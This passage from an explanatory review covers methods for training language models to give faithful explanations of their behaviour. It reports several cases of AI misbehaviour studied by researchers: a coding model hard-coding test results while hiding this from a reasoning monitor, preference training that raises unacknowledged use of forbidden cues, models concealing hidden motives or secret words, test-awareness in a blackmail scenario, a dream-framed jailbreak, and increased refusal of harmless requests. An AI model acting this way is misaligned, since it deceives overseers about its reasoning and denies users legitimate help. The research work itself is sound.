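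Turpin and colleagues had already used rewriting in a 2025 method called verbalisation fine-tuning. In the version that Hase and Potts tested, a judge decides whether the target model's reasoning reveals the cue's influence. If it doesn't, a language model rewrites the reasoning to mention the cue, and the target model is trained to imitate the rewritten version. On MMLU, this method raised the G-mean by 5 points, while CST raised it by 27, with better recall and fewer false alarms.

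One likely reason is that CST also penalises bad explanations, including false claims that a cue mattered. In a separate test, CST beat a version that only imitated successful explanations. Turpin and colleagues developed their method to expose reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, so a test on quiz questions may understate how well it works.

CST made little difference when a cue argued against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18% of the time, nearly as often as cues in favour of an answer (22%). Training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against. The model learned to explain the training examples perfectly but failed on new questions with the same cues. The researchers suggest this may be because language models are known to struggle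 with negation, but they did not test this.

CST usually lowered task accuracy by 1 or 2 points. Hase and Potts expect that adding a term for correct answers would prevent this. Training would then again use the combined loss on prediction and explanation.

### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

When a model's explanation doesn't match its behaviour, training can change either the explanation or the behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reinforcement learning method that can do both. The model explains its general behaviour, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination, and separately responds to a specific request of that kind. It writes the explanation without access to the response, so it can't simply restate what it did. A scoring procedure then measures how well the explanation and the response agree.

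Explanation training makes explanations that fit the behaviour more likely. Behaviour training makes responses that fit the explanation more likely. The combined loss is

λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

In this formula, λ is the weight on changing behaviour, so λ = 0 trains only the explanations and λ = 1 trains only the responses. When the researchers trained only one, they added a penalty to limit changes in the other.

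The first test of explanation training used imaginary coins. Llama-3.1-8B learned to produce sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. For 50 of the coins, it also learned to state the probability as a short computer program. Self-CTRL then trained it to describe 40 of the 50 coins it had learned only from flips, leaving ten for testing.

The score for a stated probability p, when the model's own flips contain h heads and t tails, is

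[ h × log p + t × log(1 − p) ] / (h + t)

If the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated probability of heads of 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69, and 0.3 scores −0.95. The score is highest when the stated probability matches the actual share of heads. The simulator here is a formula, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

For the ten held-out coins, the R² between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the statements do no better than giving the average for every coin. A comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Self-CTRL did about as well using 40 coins, without being given their correct probabilities. Ten coins are a small test, but a generic description would not have worked because the model had to state a different number for each.

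### Predicting refusals

The second experiment used safety-related requests in ten categories. For each category, the same Llama model described what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. The simulator, previously a formula, was now eight copies of the model, each instructed to adopt a different ethical outlook. These copies judged whether a response followed the stated rule, and the reward was the average of their verdicts. The researchers used several judges because a vague rule such as "be safe" can fit almost any response if read generously.

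To test the explanations, an auditor, Google's Gemini, read each one and wrote a request that the model should refuse according to the explanation and another that it should answer. Before training, the model refused 36% of the requests it should have refused. After explanation training, it refused 92%, and it answered 99% of the requests it should have answered.

This test depends partly on how extreme the rules are. After training, the model's privacy rule prohibited explicit instructions for identity theft. Gemini's test request was for a way to obtain a stranger's Social Security number, which many models would refuse whatever rule they stated. Some of the trained rules were also irrelevant to the topic. When asked about human control over AI, the model described refusing to give instructions for hacking credit card systems, then wrote a policy that gave an AI assistant final authority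 over a company's projects.

A second test used 400 borderline requests that Gemini had written in advance, so the explanations could not make the requests easier. Its measure, from Mayne and colleagues, is the gain, or the share of the gap between unaided and perfect accuracy that the explanations close. An improvement from 60% to 92% is a gain of 0.8, and the gain is negative if the explanations lower accuracy. The table shows this gain alongside results from the other test and safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

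| Training | Simulatability gain | Correct predictions of refusal | Successful HarmBench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Explanation only | 0.81 | 92% | Below 15% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

The gain of 0.81 is better evidence that the explanations became informative, though part of it may come from the new rules conveying that the model refuses only extreme requests. A simulator given that single fact would correctly predict that the model complies with many borderline requests.

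Behaviour training aims to make a model follow the rule it states, whereas explanation training aims to make it report what it already does. If a lender's model falsely claims to ignore postcodes, behaviour training could make the claim true for future applicants, but it would not explain why the model rejected applicants last year.

Behaviour training made the model much safer on HarmBench, but it also made the model refuse 10% of harmless requests from ordinary users, up from 1%. The stated rules may not have been essential to the result. A comparison model, rewarded only for responses that a judge thought fitted the model's own values, did slightly better on the refusal test than the model trained to follow its stated rules.

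### Rewarding mentions of influential factors

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, compare explanations with behaviour without using a simulator. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a question and check whether the answer changes. Suppose a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to help. If the question states that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. The explanation should mention "secretly" if adding the word changes the answer, and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

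The reward is 1 when the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The training data has equal numbers of both cases, so a model that always mentions the insertion gets an average reward of only 0.5. The final measure is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. If the model mentions 80 of 100 insertions that changed the answer and 20 of 100 that didn't, the correlation is 0.6.

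With random words, reinforcement learning raised the correlation to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also fine-tuned the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The fine-tuned models detected influential words about as well or better, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55, but still failed to mention them when explaining their answers.

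The results for users' opinions are harder to interpret because the paper gives the same pair of correlations, 0.664 and 0.607, for detection after fine-tuning and for disclosure after reinforcement learning. These are different abilities, so one pair may be a mistake. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. Llama reached 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, but training on opinions did not have the same effect on random words, and Qwen did not show the effect either.

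The records of which insertions mattered came from the starting model, and Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much the model's behaviour changed during training. The reward also depends on word matching, so an explanation saying that the word "secretly" made no difference would count as mentioning it, even though a simulator would predict from that explanation that the word had no effect.

### Preference training on attributions

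*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank correlation to measure how closely the parts of the input that mattered for the answer match those that mattered for the explanation. Suppose a loan model's decision depends most on postcode, then income, then debts, while its explanation depends most on income, then debts, then postcode. The rank correlation would be −0.5.

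The researchers used these comparisons for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of explanations to favour the better one. This improved the agreement without lowering task accuracy, and did so on other subjects too. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not produce comparable gains. As with CST, training seems to work better when it includes bad explanations to avoid as well as good ones to imitate.

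This reward depends on what influenced an explanation's wording, not on what the explanation claims. A false explanation can therefore score well, as it can on the noise and word-hiding tests of Wiegreffe and colleagues. For example, the postcode might cause both the denial and the words "income too low". A simulator that used the explanation to predict the decision for another postcode would expose the error.

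### Rewarding information about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, return to predicting the original output, but with no separate simulator. Their reward approximates the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, given the prompt. The model writes several chains of reasoning for a prompt x, each followed by an output. For chain z and its output o, the reward is

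[ log p(o | x, z) − log (average of p(o | x, z′) over all the chains z′) ] / length of o

Suppose a loan model writes four chains of reasoning, and the output after the first is "deny". The model gives "deny" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 after the four chains, in order. The average is 0.6, so the reward is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41 for a one-word output. If "deny" had a probability of 0.6 after every chain, the reasoning would carry no information about the decision and the reward would be 0.

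The researchers cap the reward for chains that are already informative, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. They also limit how much the output that follows a given chain can change, which discourages the model from inventing a private code. The model's behaviour can still change, because this limit does not restrict which chains the model writes.

One experiment began with a programming model that had learned to pass visible tests by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected results, while hiding this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The table shows the results of further training.

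| Further training | Programs that cheated | Programs that truly worked | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| No limit on changes to outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The full method made cheating both rarer and easier to detect. Longer reasoning can't explain this, because the second model's reasoning was about the same length and its cheating stayed almost undetectable. Most of the improvement in the programs came from changes in the model's reasoning, and the starting model would also have turned the new reasoning into working code. Like behaviour training, the method is useful for safety but does not explain what the starting model was doing.

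When training shortens a reasoning model's chains of thought, a judge rates the reasoning as less complete and readable. The method also recovered part of this loss. On GPQA, it recovered 56% while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it recovered only 24%.

A reward for predicting the original output could encourage a model to copy the answer into its reasoning, the problem LAS was meant to correct. Anwar and colleagues checked for this by deleting copied answers and testing the reasoning again, and the results hardly changed. They also found some evidence of greater faithfulness. In the programming task, cutting the reasoning short affected the outcome more than before training, and the reasoning more often described the program that followed. On three sets of harmful requests, the reasoning better predicted whether the model would comply,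 but its measured influence on the response did not increase.

Even when explanations don't copy the answer, a false reason earns the same reward as a true one if it predicts the same output. If a loan model always denies the loan after writing "income too low", the reward is high even if the postcode determined both the explanation and the denial.

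## Tying explanations to the model's internal states

Two models can give the same answer to every input and still compute it differently. The difference appears only when someone changes a value inside them.

Suppose two small loan models approve an applicant only if the income is high, the debts are low and the postcode is in a favoured district. Model A first combines income and debts into an internal value for whether the applicant can afford the loan, then checks the postcode. Model B first combines debts and postcode, then checks the income. The two models make the same decision for all eight combinations of the three conditions.

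One applicant has a low income, low debts and a favoured postcode. A researcher runs each model on this application, but copies in the internal value that the model computed for a second applicant, who meets all three conditions.

| Model | Internal value before | Internal value after | Decision before | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (income and debts first) | No | Yes | Deny | Approve |
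| B (debts and postcode first) | Yes | Yes | Deny | Deny |

Models A and B give different outputs after 12 of the 64 possible swaps. The explanation "the model first works out whether the applicant can afford the loan" is faithful for A and false for B, but no test on ordinary applications could show this.

### Training on swapped values

Li and colleagues used the outcomes of similar swaps as labels for an explainer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, instead used them to train the network itself, a method called interchange intervention training. The developer first writes a causal model, a small program whose steps people can read, and assigns each of its internal variables to a group of neurons. The training program then runs both systems on two inputs, the base and the source. In the base run of each system, it replaces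 the chosen internal value with the one from the source run. The loss is

sum over pairs of inputs of difference( causal model's output after the swap, network's output after the swap )

The researchers illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It has two internal units, one meant to represent each input, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. When only the first input is true, the first unit is 0.45. When only the second is true, the second unit is 0.50. If a swap combines these two values, the causal model outputs "true" because each value stands for a true input, but the network outputs "false" because the sum is only 0.95.

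This network is right on all four ordinary inputs but wrong on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, an interchange accuracy of 81.25%. Each unit also responds slightly to the other input, and the network relies on this extra response to reach its threshold. One training update on the swap above raised interchange accuracy to 100% without changing the network's answers on the ordinary inputs.

If the loss is zero, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that swapping the matched values always has the same effect in both. Large networks rarely reach zero loss, so researchers estimate interchange accuracy on a random sample of pairs. Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three larger tasks. In one, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the first digit determines which of the other three is the answer. On all three tasks, the method did better than both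 training the network to predict the causal model's variables as an extra task and adding training examples generated from the causal model.

The guarantee covers only the variables the developer chose, in the neurons the developer assigned to them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to predictions for people with type 1 diabetes, notes that different assignments can give different results. The method also changes the network to fit the explanation, so a lender could not use it to find out what an existing model does.

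### One network that predicts and explains

To explain an existing model, a developer can replace the hand-written program with the model's own behaviour. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, did this for classifiers that predict star ratings from restaurant reviews. They trained a second network, the proxy, on a weighted sum of two losses. The first penalises differences between the proxy's ratings and the target model's, and the second does the same for counterfactual inputs.

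Suppose a review praises the food and the service, and an edited copy criticises the food instead. The target model gives the original four stars and the copy two. The proxy reads only the original, while the program replaces the part of its activation reserved for food with the same part from an unrelated review that complains about the food. The proxy must then output two stars. Its only information about the change comes from the swap, so it has to learn to store information about the food in the reserved part. Storing information about the service there too would raise the loss, because the service in the unrelated review could be good or bad. The loss therefore discourages leakage, a protection that concept bottlenecks lack.

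A simpler version adds a marker such as "food: negative" to the review instead of swapping activations. With either version, a user can ask how the rating would change if the food were bad, without rewriting the review.

The edited copies came from CEBaB, a dataset in which people rewrote 2,299 reviews to change the food, service, noise or ambience, for a total of 15,089 texts. This gave 19,684 training pairs. Because few datasets have such edits, the researchers also paired each review with a real one that differed in the chosen concept and matched on the other three, which gave 74,574 pairs. These paired reviews can differ in many other ways, such as length or cuisine, but both versions of the proxy achieved the best results to date on CEBaB with either kind of pair, and predicted ratings about as well as the original classifiers.

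The swaps take place inside the proxy, and training uses only the target model's outputs. The proxy can therefore predict how the target would respond to a change, but its activations don't show how the target computes the response. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy instead of the target. One network would then both make and explain the decisions, and the swaps would act on the computation that users depend on.

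### Attaching a text explainer to a classifier

CAuSE, which Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, introduced in December 2025, applies swap training to explanations in words. The target is a frozen classifier for images with text, such as memes. Its encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, and its final layers, the head, turn this list into a label. The explainer has three parts:

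1. GPT-2, a small language model, receives the encoder's list in place of its first word and writes an explanation.
2. An aggregator converts GPT-2's output back into a list of the original length.
3. A copy of the head predicts the label from that list.

The loss adds four terms with equal weight:

imitation loss + output mismatch + mismatch after swaps + difference in weights

The imitation loss trains GPT-2 on reference explanations. People wrote these for two of the datasets and edited the ones GPT-4o wrote for the memes. The output mismatch compares the labels from the two heads. The third term compares the results of swapping a random 20% of the neurons in both heads at each step. The last term pulls the copied head's parameters towards the original's.

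The paper's theorem states that if the two heads are identical, meaning that they have the same weights and agree after swaps, the whole explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier. The proof also requires GPT-2 and the aggregator to return the encoder's list unchanged. The researchers prove the theorem only for an idealised case with a list of two numbers and simple heads whose weights are fixed and equal. They also assume that no two inputs produce the same list, and consider only lists that a real input could produce. Training encourages some of these conditions but doesn't ensure them.

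Even the idealised derivation does not establish its conclusion that the returned list must equal the original. It uses only swaps in which the base and the source are the same input, and a different list can give the same output in such a swap. For example, a head that compares the sum of the two numbers with zero gives the same output for (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5). Swaps between different inputs would rule out many such alternatives.

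### Whether the guarantee reaches the words

Even a complete proof would not cover the explanation that a user reads, because the copied head does not receive GPT-2's words. At each position, GPT-2 scores every word in its vocabulary, and the aggregator adds these scores across positions. Suppose CAuSE explained two loan denials, one caused by income and one by postcode. GPT-2 could write "income too low" for both but give different scores to the words it did not choose. The copied head could recover the cause from those scores and respond correctly to every swap, but the second explanation would still be false.

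After training, the developer discards the aggregator and the copied head and keeps only the part that writes the explanations. The theorem therefore applies to the component that reproduces the classifier's decision. The swap loss adjusts GPT-2 and can change its wording, but only the imitation loss scores the words themselves, by comparing them with the reference explanations.

The main test doesn't check the explainer's reason either. The researchers alter the encoder's list until the classifier changes its label, then check whether the explainer's label changes to match. The explainer's label comes from GPT-2 in the paper's text but from the copied head in its algorithm. The composite score below is the harmonic mean of the agreement rate and the share of outputs that name a valid label.

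| Classifier and task | Imitation only | With output matching | Full CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB, hateful memes | 18.2 | 10.5 | 52.7 |
| FLAVA, hateful memes | 4.5 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| VisualBERT, image and sentence | 59.2 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen-VL, image and sentence | 77.9 | 69.6 | 80.8 |
| VisualBERT, questions about images | 11.4 | 9.9 | 40.2 |

CAuSE had the highest composite score in 10 of 12 classifier-task combinations. Some of the gain comes from producing valid output more often. In the first row, the share of valid outputs rose from 10.2% to 50.1%, while agreement among the valid outputs fell from 83.0% to 55.4%.

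The score doesn't measure whether the stated reason affected the classifier's answer. For example, when asked whether a storm was going on in a picture, the classifier answered "yes", and CAuSE gave the explanation "yes because it is black and white". The researchers read this as evidence that the classifier was using a shortcut. That would be a valuable discovery, but the explanation matches the label whether or not the lack of colour had any effect. Running the classifier on a colour version of the picture would test this directly.

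The researchers tested the reasons only indirectly, by having a multimodal language model rank three explanations by how well they fitted LIME's estimate of the important words and image regions. On a scale from 0 to 2, where a three-way tie gives each explanation 1 point, CAuSE averaged 1.01 to 1.15 and GPT-2 trained only by imitation averaged 0.87 to 0.98. This advantage is small, and the researchers tested it on only one classifier.

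### Describing an activation so that another model can rebuild it

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which try to rebuild a model's activation from a written description of it, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, start with three copies of a language model. The target model stays frozen. The verbaliser receives one of the target's activations in place of a word and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method at about the same time.

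The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Untrained copies write nonsense when they receive an activation, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model might be tracking at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activations from the descriptions. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

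Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser more for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reproduce the original activations. A KL penalty, like the behavioural regulariser described earlier, keeps the wording from drifting too far. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

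The reconstruction loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. When the researchers skipped the warm start in early experiments, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE went up. To check for a hidden code in the finished NLAs, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

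The descriptions also became more informative during training, as measured by tests with known answers, such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test.

### Using the descriptions in audits

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This suggested that the model had learned to detect signs of a user's native language. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

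The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether their contents affected the model's behaviour. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the edit succeeded only about half the time.

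A second edit is more convincing because it did not contain the new answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions promised a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. These experiments provide causal evidence, which CAuSE lacks, but they test an edit's overall effect rather than each statement in a description. The second setting was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

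Researchers can also use NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. In a simulation that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, one description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though the model expressed no suspicion in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

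Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs. The researchers instead rewrote the tests to be more realistic, and separately shifted the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing. The measured rates generally moved in the expected direction, but they are only relative, because a transcript counted as showing awareness if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test. On the blackmail test, this method detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing.

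In another experiment, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers. Without access to the data that had implanted this motive, the auditor uncovered it in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. However, the NLA's verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it had the same hidden knowledge in its parameters. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies a related approach to models trained to conceal a secret word. The method describes the difference between each model's activations and those of its original version, and it recovered the word for most of the models.

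### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the target model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of statements about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of statements naming a person or thing and 24% of statements giving a detail. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same during training.

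Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and trust statements more when they recur at several nearby words. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual errors. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the reason for using an NLA. The researchers also warn that the verbaliser could draw its own conclusions from an activation and describe something the target model never represented.

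*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the summer of 2026, tested how much the truth of the descriptions depends on the warm start. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and the other on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True statements before | True statements after |
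|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning made the two NLAs' reconstructions almost equally good, but left one NLA with about a tenth as many true statements as the other. It also made the ordinary NLA less accurate, but it removed useless text. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start description, it disappeared within 100 training steps.

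Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the result. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have been systematically related to the truth, so the reconstructor could learn to decode them. For example, if a verbaliser wrote "income too low" for every applicant from a certain district, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild that district's activation from those words.

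The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual documents, and its best NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, which also shows that better reconstruction does not mean truer descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Chalnev's results in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) fit this view. The descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at extracting facts from the same activations.

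One response is to test the description with a different reader. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser against an independent one, which would not have learned any private code the other two share. It also judges each claim separately. Another response is to compare facts instead of distances, but this requires an agreed list of facts about the thing being explained, which an activation lacks. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses this approach for machine-checkable proofs about financial procedures. One network describes a proof, a second rebuilds it from the description, and a program compares the rebuilt proof with the original item by item. On 420 test proofs, 90.0% of the explanations passed when the system chose among several ways of generating the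 text, partly by using the same checker. The best single way passed 61.7%.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so a developer can't run them on every word of a long conversation. Each description covers only what one layer contains at one point and doesn't show how the model later uses it.

### Predicting behaviour through a few concepts

Reconstruction rewards a description for capturing anything in the activation, including information that never affects the output. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from Transluce, rewards predictions instead. An encoder reads the target model's activation at each word and keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives only these concepts and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has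 to pick concepts useful for many questions.

No labels are needed for the first stage of training. The target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads 32 tokens of web text. The encoder passes on concepts from the second 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16:

loss = −sum over the next tokens of log p( token | earlier tokens in this stretch, concepts )

The correct answers come from the web page, so at this stage the decoder learns to predict the page's text rather than what the target would write. Training the decoder to match the target's own predictions gave slightly worse results. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target has assumed about a user, such as whether the user is married.

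They then tested the decoder on behaviour that the target model does not report accurately. In one test, a prompt tricked the target into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking the target, stayed below 30%. On a more complicated trick, removing the limit of 16 concepts more than tripled the success rate.

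In another test, the target had to find a particular prime number, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the target usually invented a clever calculation. The decoder often revealed the shortcut, and again did best without the limit. But the decoder was given the target's activations on the user's message, which contained the shortcut, so its answers may have reflected only that a shortcut was present, not that the target used it.

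The bottleneck lets a person inspect the concepts behind an answer. This inspection is limited because the concepts also carry strengths, which can leak information just as continuous scores do in a concept bottleneck. The concepts' labels are also imprecise, since another automated system writes them from examples of text that activates each concept. Interpretability improved with more training data but began to level off at around 100 million tokens. An ordinary sparse autoencoder was better at finding concepts that matched an idea the researchers had inserted into the target's activations.

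When the target refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. A concept related to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But its label also includes full stops and references to future events, so it might be active on many harmless requests too.

In the other case, the target model wrongly treats 9.11 as greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates and times about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. This case has causal evidence, because earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error. Huang and colleagues say it is hard to design an experiment that directly tests why a model refused. Suppressing the legal concept and repeating the 50 requests would at least show whether that concept contributed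 to the refusals.

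## Explanations shaped to satisfy the grader

Many explanation rewards depend on a grader that reads text. A grader with no information about what caused the answer can only judge how good the explanation sounds, so a false explanation may get the highest score. The risk is greatest when a developer has forbidden something that would help the model score well.

### When leaving out a shortcut pays

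Suppose a lender tells a language model to decide loan applications without using the postcode. The model makes the right decision 90% of the time if it uses the postcode anyway and 60% of the time if it doesn't. A grader gives 1 point for a right decision and deducts 0.5 points if the explanation mentions that the model used the postcode. The table shows the average reward under this grader and two alternatives.

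| Postcode used? | Explanation | Grader reads only the text | Grader also has a causal test | Separate rewards for decision and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Admits it | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 and 1 |
| Yes | Omits it | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 and 0 |
| No | Falsely claims it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 and 0 |
| No | Doesn't mention it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 and 1 |

When the grader reads only the text, the model earns the most by using the postcode and leaving it out of the explanation. A larger penalty for mentioning the postcode increases the advantage of omitting it. If the deduction is 1 point, an explanation that admits using the postcode earns −0.1, while one that omits it still earns 0.9. With no deduction, both earn 0.9, so the reward doesn't favor either explanation.

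The causal test reruns the model without the postcode. If the decision changes, the grader deducts 0.5 regardless of the explanation. Ignoring the postcode now earns the highest score, 0.6. But a model that uses the postcode still doesn't score any higher for disclosing that.

In the last column, the model writes a separate report that earns 1 point if it is accurate, so an honest report always earns more than a false one. But using the postcode still adds 0.3 to the reward for the decision, so this arrangement exposes the shortcut without discouraging it.

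### Preference training with a forbidden cue

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested the first two arrangements on language models. In their algebra task, each prompt contained a "math book" with three problems and the solutions to two of them, one of which was the problem the model had to solve, and told the model not to use the solutions. In the other task, the model chose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence, such as one about a client who calls a toolmaker after hearing a good review. The prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job.

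To measure how much the models relied on these cues, the researchers replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Llama-3.1-8B solved 74.8% of the algebra problems with the solution in the prompt and 56.7% without it. Only 1.6% of its responses mentioned using the solutions.

The graders were two existing reward models, networks trained to score responses in place of a human judge. They were given the prompt and the response, but no information about how the model reached its answer. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, the larger reward model scored correct answers lower if they included an admission of using them. Without that instruction, it scored correct answers highly with or without the admission.

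The researchers first used this reward model to pick the best of 16 responses to each question, without training the language model. Accuracy on the algebra task rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The same procedure raised accuracy from 56.4% to 78.6% when the forbidden solution was absent, so much of the improvement did not come from using it. The advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0.

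The pronoun task gives clearer evidence. Picking the best of 16 responses raised the share of stereotyped choices from 56.7% to 72.4% when the sentence included the profession, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% when it didn't. The reward model therefore gave higher scores to responses that relied on the profession. Acknowledgements of stereotyping rose by less, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

Next, the researchers trained the language models on the reward models' preferences. For each question, the model wrote ten responses, and the researchers paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. In 7 of 8 comparisons, training on these pairs widened the gap between results with and without the cue, while the gap in acknowledgements grew by less or narrowed. The effect was especially large for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Before training, having the solution raised its algebra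 accuracy by 7.9 points. After training with the larger reward model, having the solution raised accuracy by 26.2 points, but the model acknowledged using the solutions in only 0.5% of responses.

### Giving the reward model causal evidence

To give the reward model the missing information, Ferreira and colleagues ran the language model on each question with and without the cue. If the comparison suggested that the cue had determined the answer, they added a disclaimer to the response stating that the model had used the solutions or relied on stereotypes. The reward model, which needed no retraining, then scored the response with this disclaimer, whether or not the original explanation had mentioned the cue.

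They tried two rules for adding the disclaimer. The broad rule adds it whenever the answer differs with and without the cue. The narrow rule adds it only if the answer is right or stereotyped with the cue but not without it. The broad rule doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it produces more false alarms because a model's answers can also change by chance.

False alarms matter because they penalise models that obey the instruction. In the loan example, suppose the causal test catches a share d of the decisions that used the postcode and wrongly flags a share f of those that didn't. Ignoring the postcode earns more only if

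0.6 − 0.5f > 0.9 − 0.5d

which means that d − f must exceed 0.6. A test that catches 80% of violations but wrongly flags 30% of honest decisions falls short, so using the postcode would still pay.

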